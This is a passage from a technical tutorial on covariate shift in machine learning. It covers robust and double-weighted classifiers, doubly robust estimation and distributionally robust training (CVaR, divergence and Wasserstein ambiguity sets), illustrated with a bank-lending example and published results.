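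They also sorted documents into six categories using machine translations of each text. In one task they trained on English and French features and tested on German and French ones, so only the French view stayed the same. Over four such tasks, the fully cautious model scored between 2.38 and 2.54 bits, close to the 2.58 bits of a uniform guess. Feature views scored between 1.69 and 1.96. Reweighting scored between 6.15 and 10.39, and logistic regression was worse still.

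These tasks suited the method because the experimenters kept one view fixed and changed the other completely. Replacing English features with German ones probably also changes P(y|x), so the task partly tests whether the model can ignore an input that has lost its meaning. This ability is still useful, for example when one of several sensors fails.

### Richer features and a different loss

A designer can also keep P_gen equal to the source distribution and add statistics, for example through a kernel. In the synthetic example from the previous section, this lowered both the target log loss and the target entropy.

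Liu and colleagues then compared kernel and linear versions of three methods on real data, with 200 source and 200 target examples for each of the first four datasets below and 2,000 of each for the handwritten digits. The kernel supplied second-order features. These are some of the average log losses in bits:

| Dataset | Uniform guess | Robust, linear → kernel | Reweighted, linear → kernel | Logistic regression, linear → kernel |
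|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.94 → 1.92 | 4.94 → 87.69 | 8.15 → 16.41 |
| Satellite images | 2.81 | 2.57 → 2.44 | 8.95 → 111.57 | 13.27 → 205.27 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.55 → 2.53 | 4.01 → 83.75 | 4.37 → 9.62 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.59 → 1.58 | 2.09 → 6.91 | 8.73 → 8.52 |
| Digits, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.44 |

On the first three datasets, the extra features made the other two methods much worse. Outside the source data, a curved pattern fitted to it can give predictions that are more wrong and more confident than those from a straight one. For the robust classifier, the same features are extra constraints on the adversary, and its loss went down slightly. But its loss stayed near that of a uniform guess on Vehicle and Abalone, so kernels did little to make its predictions informative there. On the digits, where the shift was added noise, the loss of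 plain logistic regression with kernels came within 0.02 bits of the robust classifier's.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the kernel version's target loss converges to the best possible one as source data accumulate. The proof assumes an exact density ratio, a source that gives every input some probability, a kernel that can approximate any continuous function, and a penalty that shrinks at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, enough data and rich enough features will eventually outweigh the model's caution wherever r(x) isn't zero, but more source data won't help where the source has no examples.

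When all mistakes are equally bad, 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, is a more natural measure than log loss. The game's constraints stay the same, and a linear program finds the best prediction at each input. With two labels, let s be the density ratio r(x) times the difference between the labels' values of θ·f(x,y). The classifier picks the favoured label with probability (1 + s)/2, up to a maximum of 1. If the difference is 4, this probability is 0.52 at a density ratio of 0.01, 0.7 at 0.1, and 1 from 0.25 upwards.

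These probabilities describe how often the classifier should choose each label to guard against the adversary. They don't estimate how likely a label is to be correct, so the bank couldn't use them as default rates. In Liu and Ziebart's tests, the 0–1 version had the highest average accuracy on all four UCI datasets. On Spam it reached 75.7%, compared with 71.1% for the same method without a correction for shift and 72.4% for a support vector machine. Reweighting the support vector machine did not change its average accuracy on any dataset.

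### Weighting both training and target examples

Segovia-Martín and colleagues let a single number set the amount of extrapolation. Their double weighting, described above with both ratios capped at 1, has a general form with an adjustable cap C:

training weight β(x) = min(w(x), C)

prediction weight α(x) = min(C r(x), 1)

As before, the training weight applies to the statistics and the prediction weight replaces r(x). P_trg(x) α(x) and P_src(x) β(x) now both equal the smaller of P_trg(x) and C P_src(x). This shared quantity matches the target density wherever the source has enough examples and is capped at C times the source density elsewhere. Rescaled to sum to one, it is a generalisation distribution.

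If C is at least the largest importance weight, α is 1 everywhere and the method is importance weighting. If C is below the smallest, β is constant and the method is the robust classifier. Between these values, lowering C makes the statistics more accurate and shrinks the region where the model predicts confidently.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues use an error bound to measure the gain in accuracy. If B is the largest importance weight and the designer sets the cap C to B/√D, the bound is the same as for importance weighting with D times as many examples. In the bank example B is 20, so a cap of 5 gives D = 16. That factor of 16 overstates the practical gain, because the bound depends only on the largest weight. The second moment of the weights falls roughly fivefold, from 4.6 to 0.9. In exchange, the predicted default rate for low-income applicants rises from 5% to about 30%.

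Double weighting also works when neither population covers the other. Segovia-Martín and colleagues drew source and target from two clusters of points mixed in different proportions. Reweighting did badly when the source had few points from a cluster that was common in the target, and the robust classifier did badly when the target had few points from a cluster that was common in the source, while double weighting worked in both cases.

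Double weighting made its largest gains on real data with newsgroup posts, where the training and test sets date from different periods. Over five pairs of topics, reweighting misclassified 37% to 43% of posts, the robust classifier 40% to 42%, and double weighting 11% to 22%. Part of this gain may not come from the cap, because double weighting also set a separate penalty for each statistic, which the older methods did not. That could matter a lot with 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples. On the smaller datasets, the differences were often only a few percentage points, and a method that softens the importance weights frequently did equally well. *A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) extends the approach to changes in how common each label is, and to several sources, each with its own weights.

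### The case for extrapolating freely

All of these methods extrapolate cautiously where source data are sparse. If the model is well specified, this caution wastes information. As described earlier, Ge and colleagues proved that plain maximum likelihood on source data is then optimal up to a constant factor, and showed that importance weighting can only increase the bound on the excess loss.

When a straight line is the correct model, the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(m,1), weighting multiplies the excess loss in large samples by exp(m²), which is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and 55 for a shift of two. When the model is wrong, as with the straight line fitted to y = x² earlier, the weighted fit can have the lower loss, and Ge and colleagues found misspecified cases in which it is optimal.

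The maximum likelihood guarantee from Ge and colleagues can also require a very large sample. In their logistic regression example with d inputs, the target moves a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the label. The excess loss grows in proportion to d + r², so with d = 10 and r = 3 it is roughly double what it would be without the shift. But the proof requires a sample of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), or about 7 million examples, before constants and logarithmic factors. They acknowledge that this threshold may be higher than necessary.

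Flexible models can extrapolate well without weights too. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function f by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions, so a larger penalty λ makes the fit smoother. They proved that if no importance weight exceeds B, the unweighted fit achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. The designer needs to know B but not the individual weights. In effect, the shift reduces the sample from n examples to n/B. For one common class of smooth functions, the error bound grows as B^(2/3) and the best λ shrinks as B^(−1/3). With the bank's B of 20, the bound is about 7 times as large as it would be without shift, and λ should be divided by about 2.7.

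The penalty has to shrink because it flattens the fit most where few source examples counteract it, and the target may have many inputs there. Choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation on source data will therefore tend to give too large a value. Without shift, a fixed limit on ‖f‖ works as well as a penalty. But Ma and colleagues constructed shifts under which the penalised fit converges to the true function and the limited fit never does, even though the true function satisfies the limit. The limited fit fails because it uses up its flexibility where the source has most of its examples.

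When the importance weights have no upper bound but a finite second moment V², Ma and colleagues go back to weighting and cap the weights at √(nV²). The error then depends on n/V², the effective sample size from the first section. With 10,000 examples and a shift of three standard deviations, the effective sample size is about one, so the guarantee has no practical value. The method also needs the true weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proves near-optimal rates with estimated weights, given enough unlabelled examples relative to labelled ones.

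These results on flexible models assume that the true function belongs to the class being fitted. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) found that when it doesn't, weighting is needed to get the best approximation on the target, just as it is for a misspecified straight line. Flexibility makes it more plausible that the class contains the true function, but a designer who drops the weights is still relying on that assumption.

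### Doubly robust estimation

A designer may be unsure about both the model and the weights. Doubly robust estimation, which *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) brought to covariate shift, combines the two so that errors in one can offset errors in the other. It starts from an estimate ŵ of the importance weights and a preliminary regression model f̂₀, and then chooses the final model f to minimise

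(1/n) Σ_source ŵ(xᵢ) [(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (f̂₀(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) Σ_target (f̂₀(xⱼ) − f(xⱼ))²

The last term trains f on the m target inputs, using the preliminary model's predictions in place of the missing labels. The first term corrects for that model's mistakes, as measured on the source.

If ŵ is exact, the two terms containing f̂₀ cancel on average, leaving the ordinary importance-weighted loss even if f̂₀ is poor. If f̂₀ is exact, the expected value of the square bracket is just the noise in y, which doesn't depend on f, so errors in ŵ don't bias the choice of f. The method also reduces variance, because the part of the bracket that depends on f is proportional to the preliminary model's residual, yᵢ − f̂₀(xᵢ), so large weights have less effect when that residual is small.

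Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved the first finite-sample guarantees for the doubly robust method. The main error term is proportional to the product of the errors in ŵ and f̂₀. With 10,000 examples, if both errors shrink as n^(−1/4), each is around 0.1 and their product is around 0.01. Importance weighting alone would need weights with an error of about 0.01 to do as well. Li, Lam and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, used a similar idea. They combined weights with the residuals of a flexible regression and showed that the resulting estimator converges at least as fast as the best known rate for either method alone.

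But the protection is limited. Lee and Ma's bound still grows with the largest estimated weight, and it assumes that the final model can express the true function. Where the source has no examples, there are no residuals to correct the preliminary model, so f extrapolates as that model does.

Full weighting sometimes overcorrects. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) treats part of the difference between source and target as random variation and reweights only for the rest, the systematic part. On datasets with several kinds of shift, its estimates had lower mean squared error than those from standard methods that correct for the whole difference in inputs.

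### Choosing without target labels

Held-out labels come from the source, but weighting the held-out losses by w(x) gives an unbiased estimate of any method's target loss, which can be used to choose among the methods. Liu and Ziebart tuned their robust classifiers this way, as did Liu and colleagues, and both groups warn that the estimate can have a high variance. The estimate is useless when the effective sample size is one, so this check works best for small shifts, where the choice of method matters least.

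For feature views, Liu and Ziebart measured a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each input's source and target distributions, and trusted the inputs that scored below 0.1. This needs no labels, but the threshold is a rule of thumb. The divergence also measures only how much an input's distribution has shifted, not how unstable the weights for the remaining inputs will be. Liu and Ziebart suggest drawing on expert knowledge as well.

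Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose D, and with it the cap C, by computing the guaranteed worst-case loss for several values of D and taking the one with the lowest loss. The calculation uses only source labels and target inputs, and in their experiments the resulting errors were close to those of the best value found by trying several. But a wrong constraint can also produce a low guaranteed loss. In the bank table, the guaranteed loss falls with every step towards the target, so this rule would select full reweighting unless the adversary also had a margin for sampling error. Segovia-Martín and colleagues include a margin, but they set it to the smallest value that leaves the adversary at least one permitted labelling. The worst-case loss is then only approximately an upper bound on the true loss.

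A bank could begin with the effective sample size, which it can calculate for each candidate P_gen before fitting anything. If that number is small, the reweighted statistics are too noisy to use, and the bank has to choose between predicting cautiously and trusting the form of the model. To test that form, it could set aside its lowest-income borrowers, train on the others and see how well each method predicts defaults in the group it set aside. Good results would support extrapolating a little further down the income scale, though they couldn't rule out a change in the pattern of defaults below the lowest income on record.

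If the effective sample size is adequate, the remaining question is whether the few low-income borrowers on file are representative. The break-even rate of 21% helps because loan officers can more easily judge whether a default rate that high is plausible than choose a value for C.

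## Training against the worst-case inputs

Most of the methods so far need a good idea of what the target inputs look like, which a bank preparing for the next recession doesn't have. But it can let an adversary choose the applicants, and train the model for the worst choice:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in U of Σₓ Q(x) R(x)

θ denotes the model's parameters, and R(x) is the conditional risk, the model's expected loss at input x when the label follows P(y|x). Under covariate shift, the adversary can change only how often each input occurs, so the ambiguity set U contains only input distributions.

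### Ambiguity sets over inputs

Most ambiguity sets limit the importance weights w(x) = Q(x)/P_src(x). In the simplest one, every weight must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Since δ is below 1, no kind of input can become twice as common as before, so this set covers only mild shifts. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to study how a manufacturer can choose which sensors to build into a device before knowing where customers will use it.

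An f-divergence ball instead limits the weights on average. It contains every Q with E_src[f(w(x))] ≤ δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. Because the weights average 1, the Pearson condition is the same as E_src[w²] ≤ 1 + δ. The radius δ therefore limits the second moment, which determines the effective sample size of importance weighting. With δ = 1, the bank prepares for shifts that would leave importance weighting with an effective sample size of at least half the actual sample size.

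The worst case over a Pearson ball also has a simple form. Write w = 1 + u, where u averages 0 and has a variance of at most δ. Then

E_src[wR] = E_src[R] + E_src[u(R − E_src[R])] ≤ E_src[R] + √δ · (standard deviation of R)

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the adversary can reach this bound unless doing so would require negative weights. Training against the ball thus adds a penalty for uneven performance across inputs.

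A third option is to allow every subpopulation above a certain size. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, treat the source as a mixture αQ + (1 − α)Q₁, in which Q can be any group that makes up at least a fraction α. This is the same as requiring w(x) ≤ 1/α. The bank's current applicants, 20% of whom have low incomes, fit this description with α = 0.05, because they match a group made up of all the low-income borrowers (1% of the records) and a random selection of other borrowers (4% of the records).

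These sets only reweight inputs that the source already contains, whereas a Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move them, so it can place applicants at incomes that no past borrower had. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If low earners make $20,000 and everyone else makes $40,000, raising the low-income share from 1% to 20% means moving 19% of people by $20,000, a distance of $3,800. Even if the adversary can't change labels, a borrower moved to a lower income keeps the old label, so P(y|x) changes at the new income. A Wasserstein ball is therefore a natural choice for guarding against small changes to every input, such as those from a drifting sensor, but it doesn't describe a pure change in who applies.

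### From subpopulations to CVaR

If each subpopulation must make up at least a fraction α of the source, the adversary chooses weights between 0 and 1/α that average 1. To maximize the risk, it gives weight 1/α to the inputs with the highest conditional risk until those inputs make up a fraction α of the source, and 0 to the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the average risk over those inputs, which is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average risk, and as α shrinks toward 0 it approaches the highest conditional risk at any input.

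Finding the worst inputs by sorting is awkward during training, because their order changes with θ. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a formula in 2000 that avoids this. For any threshold η and any permitted weights,

E_src[wR] = η + E_src[w(R − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_src[(R − η)₊]

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The first step holds because the weights average 1, and the second because they lie between 0 and 1/α. The two sides are equal when η is the cut-off for the worst fraction α and the weights are the adversary's best choice, so

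CVaR_α(R) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) E_src[(R − η)₊] }

The designer can minimise over θ and η together, and the problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ. Suppose the bank's model has a conditional risk of 1 bit for low-income people and 0.2 bits for everyone else. Its average risk on past borrowers, 1% of whom have low incomes, is 0.208 bits. At α = 0.05 the best threshold is 0.2, and the CVaR is 0.2 + 20 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.36 bits. This is also the average risk when 20% of applicants have low incomes.

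### Conditional risks instead of single losses

Each training example gives a single loss rather than the conditional risk R(x), so the easiest approach is to put these losses into the CVaR formula. The adversary then chooses pairs of inputs and labels, which gives the joint worst case. Duchi and colleagues argue for the marginal worst case, in which the adversary chooses only inputs and the formula uses R(x).

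The joint and marginal worst cases can differ greatly. Suppose that label noise gives every input a 10% chance of a loss of 1, and that the loss is otherwise 0. At α = 0.1, the joint adversary selects the examples with noisy labels, so the worst case is 1.0. The marginal adversary can select only by input. Every input has a conditional risk of 0.1, so the average loss is 0.1 in every subpopulation it can choose, including the worst. Covariate shift can't produce a population in which all the labels are wrong, so training against one makes a model needlessly cautious. The joint worst case is never below the marginal one, because averaging the losses at each input before applying the threshold can't increase the amount above it. The two are equal when the input determines the label.

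Duchi and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a line through the origin. For 15% of the data, x is negative and y = |x| exactly. For the other 85%, x is positive and y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Minimising the average absolute error gives a slope of 1, with an average error of 1.0 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority. A slope of about 0.63 would give both groups an error of 0.82. But the largest single errors mostly come from noise in the majority, so the joint adversary puts most of its weight there and little on the minority, which the model fits badly.

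### Estimating the marginal worst case

If several people label each input, as is common with human annotation, the designer can average the losses at each input and use the averages in the CVaR formula. With n inputs and m labels for each, the error is of order 1/√n or 1/√m, whichever is larger. The bank can't do this because it sees only one outcome, default or repayment, for each borrower.

For single labels, Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

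E_src[(R(x) − η)₊] = maximum over h of E_src[h(x)(loss − η)]

where h(x) lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much of each input the adversary includes. This no longer requires R(x), because single losses average out to it. But if every input in the sample is different, an unrestricted h can pick out individual examples, and the result is the joint worst case again. So they require h to be smooth. If the adversary includes one borrower with a large loss, it must also include borrowers with similar inputs, most of whom may have repaid.

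They tried three ways of restricting h in simulations and chose one that also replaces the average of (R − η)₊ with a somewhat larger quantity, for example the root mean square. In that case, the designer minimises over θ, η and a table of non-negative numbers B_ij:

(1/α) { [(1/n) Σᵢ (lossᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (B_ij − B_ji) − η)₊²]^(1/2) + (L/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ B_ij } + η

B_ij is the amount of loss transferred from example i to example j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. An isolated large loss can be spread over its neighbours with little penalty, but spreading a whole region of large losses incurs a large one, so the region still counts. The ratio L/ε sets the size of the penalty. When it is very high, no transfers are worthwhile and the method becomes joint training, while at zero the method reduces to ordinary training. The table of B_ij values has n² entries, or 100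 million for 10,000 borrowers, which limits the direct use of the method on large datasets.

The proof that the marginal method works assumes a bounded loss and a conditional risk that changes gradually with x. In d dimensions, the guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten input variables, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues also proved that the estimate becomes a valid upper bound on the worst case at the faster rate n^(−1/4). In their simulations, the method did better than the slow rate suggests. It clearly beat ordinary and joint training from about 500 examples with up to 10 input variables, but needed more than 1,000 examples with 50.

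The method can be extended to hidden variables that affect the label, such as loan officers' impressions from interviews. The designer limits how much such a variable can change the conditional risk. A limit of zero gives the marginal method, and raising the limit gradually moves the result towards the joint one. The joint worst case is therefore a reasonable choice for a designer who expects a large conditional shift of unknown form.

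In one of three tests on real data, 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words, and a model learned from 1,989 individual ratings. All the methods had a low average error. On the worst 5% or so of word pairs, ordinary training was close to random, joint training cut the error by nearly half, and marginal training cut it further. In another test, models trained to predict the quality of red wines were tested on white ones. Marginal training did best on the white wines as a whole and on their worst subgroups, over a wide range of values of L/ε. The guarantee didn't cover this result, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines.

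The third task was to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, a dataset known for racial disparities. The model was linear, α was 0.4, and the methods did not use the demographic splits as groups. For each attribute, Duchi and colleagues split the test set in two and reported the error on the worse half, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data:

| Attribute defining the split | Ordinary training, % error | Change with joint training, points | Change with marginal training, points |
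|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The joint column shows the better of two versions. Marginal training avoided the harm that joint training caused, but its gains were small, and it did not help with the split by youth, where ordinary training had its highest error. Its benefit was much clearer on the word pairs, where repeated ratings also let the researchers tune L/ε directly against the worst case.

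### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, the joint approach has a more basic problem, because it can favor the same classifiers as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with 0–1 loss, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

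Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of source examples. Every loss is 0 or 1, so the adversary can raise the error only by moving weight from correct predictions to wrong ones. The worst-case error is e + √(δe(1 − e)) for a Pearson ball and e/α for joint subpopulations, each capped at 1. Both depend only on e and rise with it, so minimising the worst case is the same as minimising e.

The joint worst case can favour a classifier that does worse when the mix of ages changes. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 10% of borrowers in every age group. Classifier B misclassifies only 9% of borrowers overall, but all of them are under 25, an age group that makes up 10% of the total. The joint worst case favours B at every α above 0.1. If the next applicants are all under 25, however, A will misclassify 10% of them and B 90%.

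If A's mistakes come from label noise, the marginal worst case at α = 0.1 is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so it distinguishes these classifiers. But if the inputs determine the labels exactly, each conditional risk is also 0 or 1, and the exact marginal worst case again depends only on the error rate. The smoothness requirement still helps, because the adversary can't select A's scattered mistakes without including the correct predictions around them.

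In practice, classifiers train on a smoother substitute for 0–1 loss, such as log loss. Hu and colleagues showed that this doesn't solve the problem. The adversary's weight on an example depends only on the size of its loss, so the robust gradient has the form

(1/n) Σᵢ w(lossᵢ) ∇lossᵢ

which is also the gradient of ordinary training with a different loss. This new loss is steeper, meaning that it reacts more strongly to large errors, including those from mislabelled examples. They proved this for models with a single output, including neural networks. With unlimited data and a model that can express any function, they proved that robust training picks the most likely source label wherever the adversary's distribution has any weight.

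That last result is a limited concern under covariate shift, because the most likely label at each input is the same in the source and the target, and an unrestricted model should return it. The collapse matters for restricted models, which have to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another. It also applies to error rates, not to predicted probabilities. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, joint training achieved the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, which is the quantity it minimises. A bank that uses the predicted probabilities and judges them by log loss therefore gets the protection it trained for, though against many distributions that covariate shift could never produce.

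### Letting only group proportions change

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give the adversary less freedom. The designer divides the training data into groups, and the adversary may change how common each group is but not the distribution within it. All members of a group get the same weight, so the adversary can no longer single out mistakes. With a Pearson ball and a moderate radius, the objective becomes

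average risk + √δ · (standard deviation of risk between groups)

For classifiers A and B above, with people under 25 as one group and everyone else as another, the second term is zero for A and large for B.

They compared ordinary, joint and group-based training on eight datasets with linear models and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. The worst-case error in this selection of the results is the highest that the adversary can produce by changing the proportions of the groups:

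| Dataset and groups | Error without shift, % (ordinary / joint / group) | Worst-case error, % (ordinary / joint / group) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| Letter, by class | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
| Newsgroups, by subcategory | 19.0 / 20.6 / 23.3 | 35.6 / 37.8 / 31.1 |
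| Letter, by subcategory | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2 | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0 |

Group-based training lowered the worst-case error in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Joint training had a higher error without shift than ordinary training in all 12, and a higher worst-case error in 9. On the letters grouped by subcategory, group-based training cut the worst-case error by 9 points but nearly doubled the error without shift. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so it shows only that the method works when the designer has foreseen the kind of shift. Groups based on class labels describe a change in how common each label is. For covariate shift, the bank would have to group people by inputs such as age or income.

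Knowing the groups still leaves the problem of noise. With squared loss, the risk in a group is μ² + σ², where μ is the average error of the predictions and σ² is the variance around it. An adversary that looks at total risk may therefore concentrate on a group whose outcomes are simply hard to predict. The marginal method has the same weakness, because conditional risk includes noise that no model can remove. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, avoids this for linear models with known groups, such as patients from different hospitals, by minimising

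average of σ² + γ · CVaR_α(μ²)

The adversary now acts only on the systematic errors, and γ sets how large a shift the model is trained to handle. In one of Londschien's examples, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. If the penalty uses the ordinary average of μ², γ must be at least 10 to cover the rare shifts, and the model is then also trained to handle shifts of size 3 in the common direction, where the data only have shifts of size 1. With CVaR at α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

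Group-based methods run into a separate difficulty in large networks that fit every training example, which comes up under "Where the guarantees fail".

### Choosing the radius

Each ambiguity set measures the size of a shift in its own way. The bank's current applicants, for whom the low-income share has risen from 1% to 20%, show how different the numbers can look:

| Ambiguity set | Setting that just includes the applicants | Meaning |
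|---|---|---|
| Weights within 1 ± δ | None, since δ is below 1 | Largest relative change in any input's frequency |
| Subpopulations | α = 0.05 | Smallest share of past borrowers that could make up the target |
| Pearson ball | δ = 3.65 | Second moment of the weights, minus 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | δ = 0.43 | Average log weight over the target |
| Wasserstein ball | $3,800 | Average change in income per person |
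| Contamination | ε = 0.19 | Share of applicants who could come from anywhere |

The contamination set in the last row comes from robust statistics, and Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, adapted it for training models. A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions that someone considers plausible. Theirs contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the source distribution and R can be anything. The worst case is

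(1 − ε) · average loss + ε · highest possible loss

The adversary here adds new cases that need not resemble anything in the source, whereas in CVaR it deletes the cases with low losses and keeps the rest. The radius ε is unusually easy to interpret. A manager who expects about one applicant in ten to be of an entirely new kind can set ε = 0.1.

The highest possible loss may be infinite, so Chen and colleagues restrict the added cases to a "bulk" region that contains most of the source. They control the loss outside this region with an assumption about how heavy its tail is. To be 95% confident that the region holds at least 95% of the source, their method needs at least 738 examples that were not used to choose the region's shape. The added cases can have any labels within the region, so the set covers conditional shift and is often more cautious than covariate shift requires.

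Nobody can work out ε, or any other radius in the table, from the training data, because those data contain none of the new cases. Chen and colleagues chose their radius by simulating a shift. To predict house prices in western California from data on the eastern half, they divided the east into geographical blocks, trained on some and validated on the others. The resulting model had a 14% lower mean absolute error in the west than the best competing method, which used a Wasserstein ball, and its largest errors were about 10% lower. Choosing a radius this way works if differences within the east resemble the difference between east and west, and it would be sensible for a bank with records from several regions or an earlier downturn.

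They also combined contamination with known groups in a test on toxic online comments, using a linear classifier and 16 groups defined by identity and label. Ordinary training classified 89.1% of comments correctly, but only 2.2% of those in its worst group. CVaR on single losses raised worst-group accuracy to 23.0%, training against the worst mixture of groups raised it to 45.6%, and adding contamination raised it to 51.6%, with 82.8% accuracy overall. The CVaR result shows that the collapse is not complete in practice, because a steeper loss can still lead to a different classifier when the model is restricted. But the methods that used the known groups had about twice CVaR's worst-group accuracy.

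A slightly wrong α may matter less than the wrong kind of set. In one of Duchi and colleagues' simulations, the minority made up 15% of the data and the marginal method was trained with α = 0.3. Its worst-case loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model given the groups, at every subpopulation size tested.

### When robust training helps on the target

A low worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the target that actually occurs. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived upper bounds on the excess loss on a particular target for Wasserstein balls. Let d be the distance between source and target, and suppose that the loss changes by at most L when an example moves by one unit. Leaving out sampling error and a term that is the same for every method, the bounds are:

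- ordinary training: L · d
- robust training with radius r: L · (d − r)₊ + C(r)

C(r) is how much the adversary can raise the loss of the best source model. It is at most L · r, so for a radius up to d, the robust bound is at least as good as the ordinary one. The robust bound is clearly better if the best source model is less sensitive to shifts than L allows. Once r exceeds d, a larger radius only increases C(r).

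An example from the same work shows that a better bound need not mean a better model. The loss is |1 − tz|, where the designer chooses t between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in the source. Ordinary training gives t = 1, and so does robust training for every radius below 1, so the two models have the same loss on every target.

The example also includes robust satisficing, an alternative to fixing a radius. The designer accepts a certain extra loss on the source, then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from the source. Accepting an extra loss of 0.6 gives t = 0.4. If z is 2 in the target, the loss is 0.2, compared with 1 for ordinary training. If z stays at 1, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.6 and ordinary training has 0. If z falls to 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.5. Whether robustness reduces the loss depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

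Li and colleagues therefore compare the methods for a designer who has partial information about the shift. If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, setting r = d removes the first term of the robust bound, which favours the Wasserstein ball over satisficing. If the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, satisficing can have the better bound, because it still limits the harm from shifts outside the expected range. With no information about the shift, they see no principled way to choose the settings for either method. These comparisons do not prove that robust training will beat ordinary training on a given target.

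### Using the knowledge that only the inputs shift

The most useful information is often the type of shift. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, argue that some structure, such as covariate shift, is necessary to avoid solutions too cautious to be useful. To see how much knowing the type of shift can save the bank, suppose that 20% of low-income borrowers and 5% of other borrowers default, and that the bank must set aside reserves for the highest default rate it considers possible.

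| What the bank assumes about future applicants | Highest default rate |
|---|---|
| Any 5% of past borrowers, chosen by inputs and outcomes | 100% |
| Any 5% of past borrowers, chosen by income only | 8% |
| 10% have low incomes, and default rates at each income stay the same | 6.5% |

More than 5% of past borrowers defaulted, so a joint adversary can fill the whole population with defaulters. If it can choose only by income, it can at most raise the low-income share to 20%. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that the default rate at each income stays the same, and knowing the new applicants' incomes adds a smaller reduction. If that assumption fails, for example because a recession raises the default rate at every income, reserves of 8% may be too small.

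Cai and colleagues use this structure to choose decisions when costs are uncertain, for example a delivery route when travel times depend on the weather. They first predict the costs and the typical size of the errors from the inputs. Then they take held-out source examples, weight them by w(x), and widen the range around the prediction until it contains the true costs for the desired weighted share of examples. The decision only has to guard against costs within that range, not against every distribution in a ball around the source. If the importance weights are exact, the probability that the range contains the true costs on the target differs from the desired level by at most

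(largest weight / smallest weight) / (number of held-out examples + 1)

The weights in the last row of the table above are 10 and 0.91, so with 1,000 held-out borrowers the difference is at most 1.1 percentage points. This reweighting is a form of conformal prediction. The section "Prediction sets with coverage guarantees" describes versions that guard against a worst-case shift.

The drawback is that Cai and colleagues' method needs unlabelled inputs from the target domain, which the bank doesn't have before the recession begins. Until then, the bank can train against the marginal worst case, with α based on how far the mix of applicants moved in earlier downturns. Once enough new applications have arrived, it can estimate the weights and prepare for the applicants it has.

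## Estimating the density ratio, and doing it in deep networks

A bank has to estimate its density ratio from two sets of inputs, one from past borrowers and one from applicants. The ratio is how common each kind of person is in one population relative to the other.

### Turning a domain classifier into a ratio

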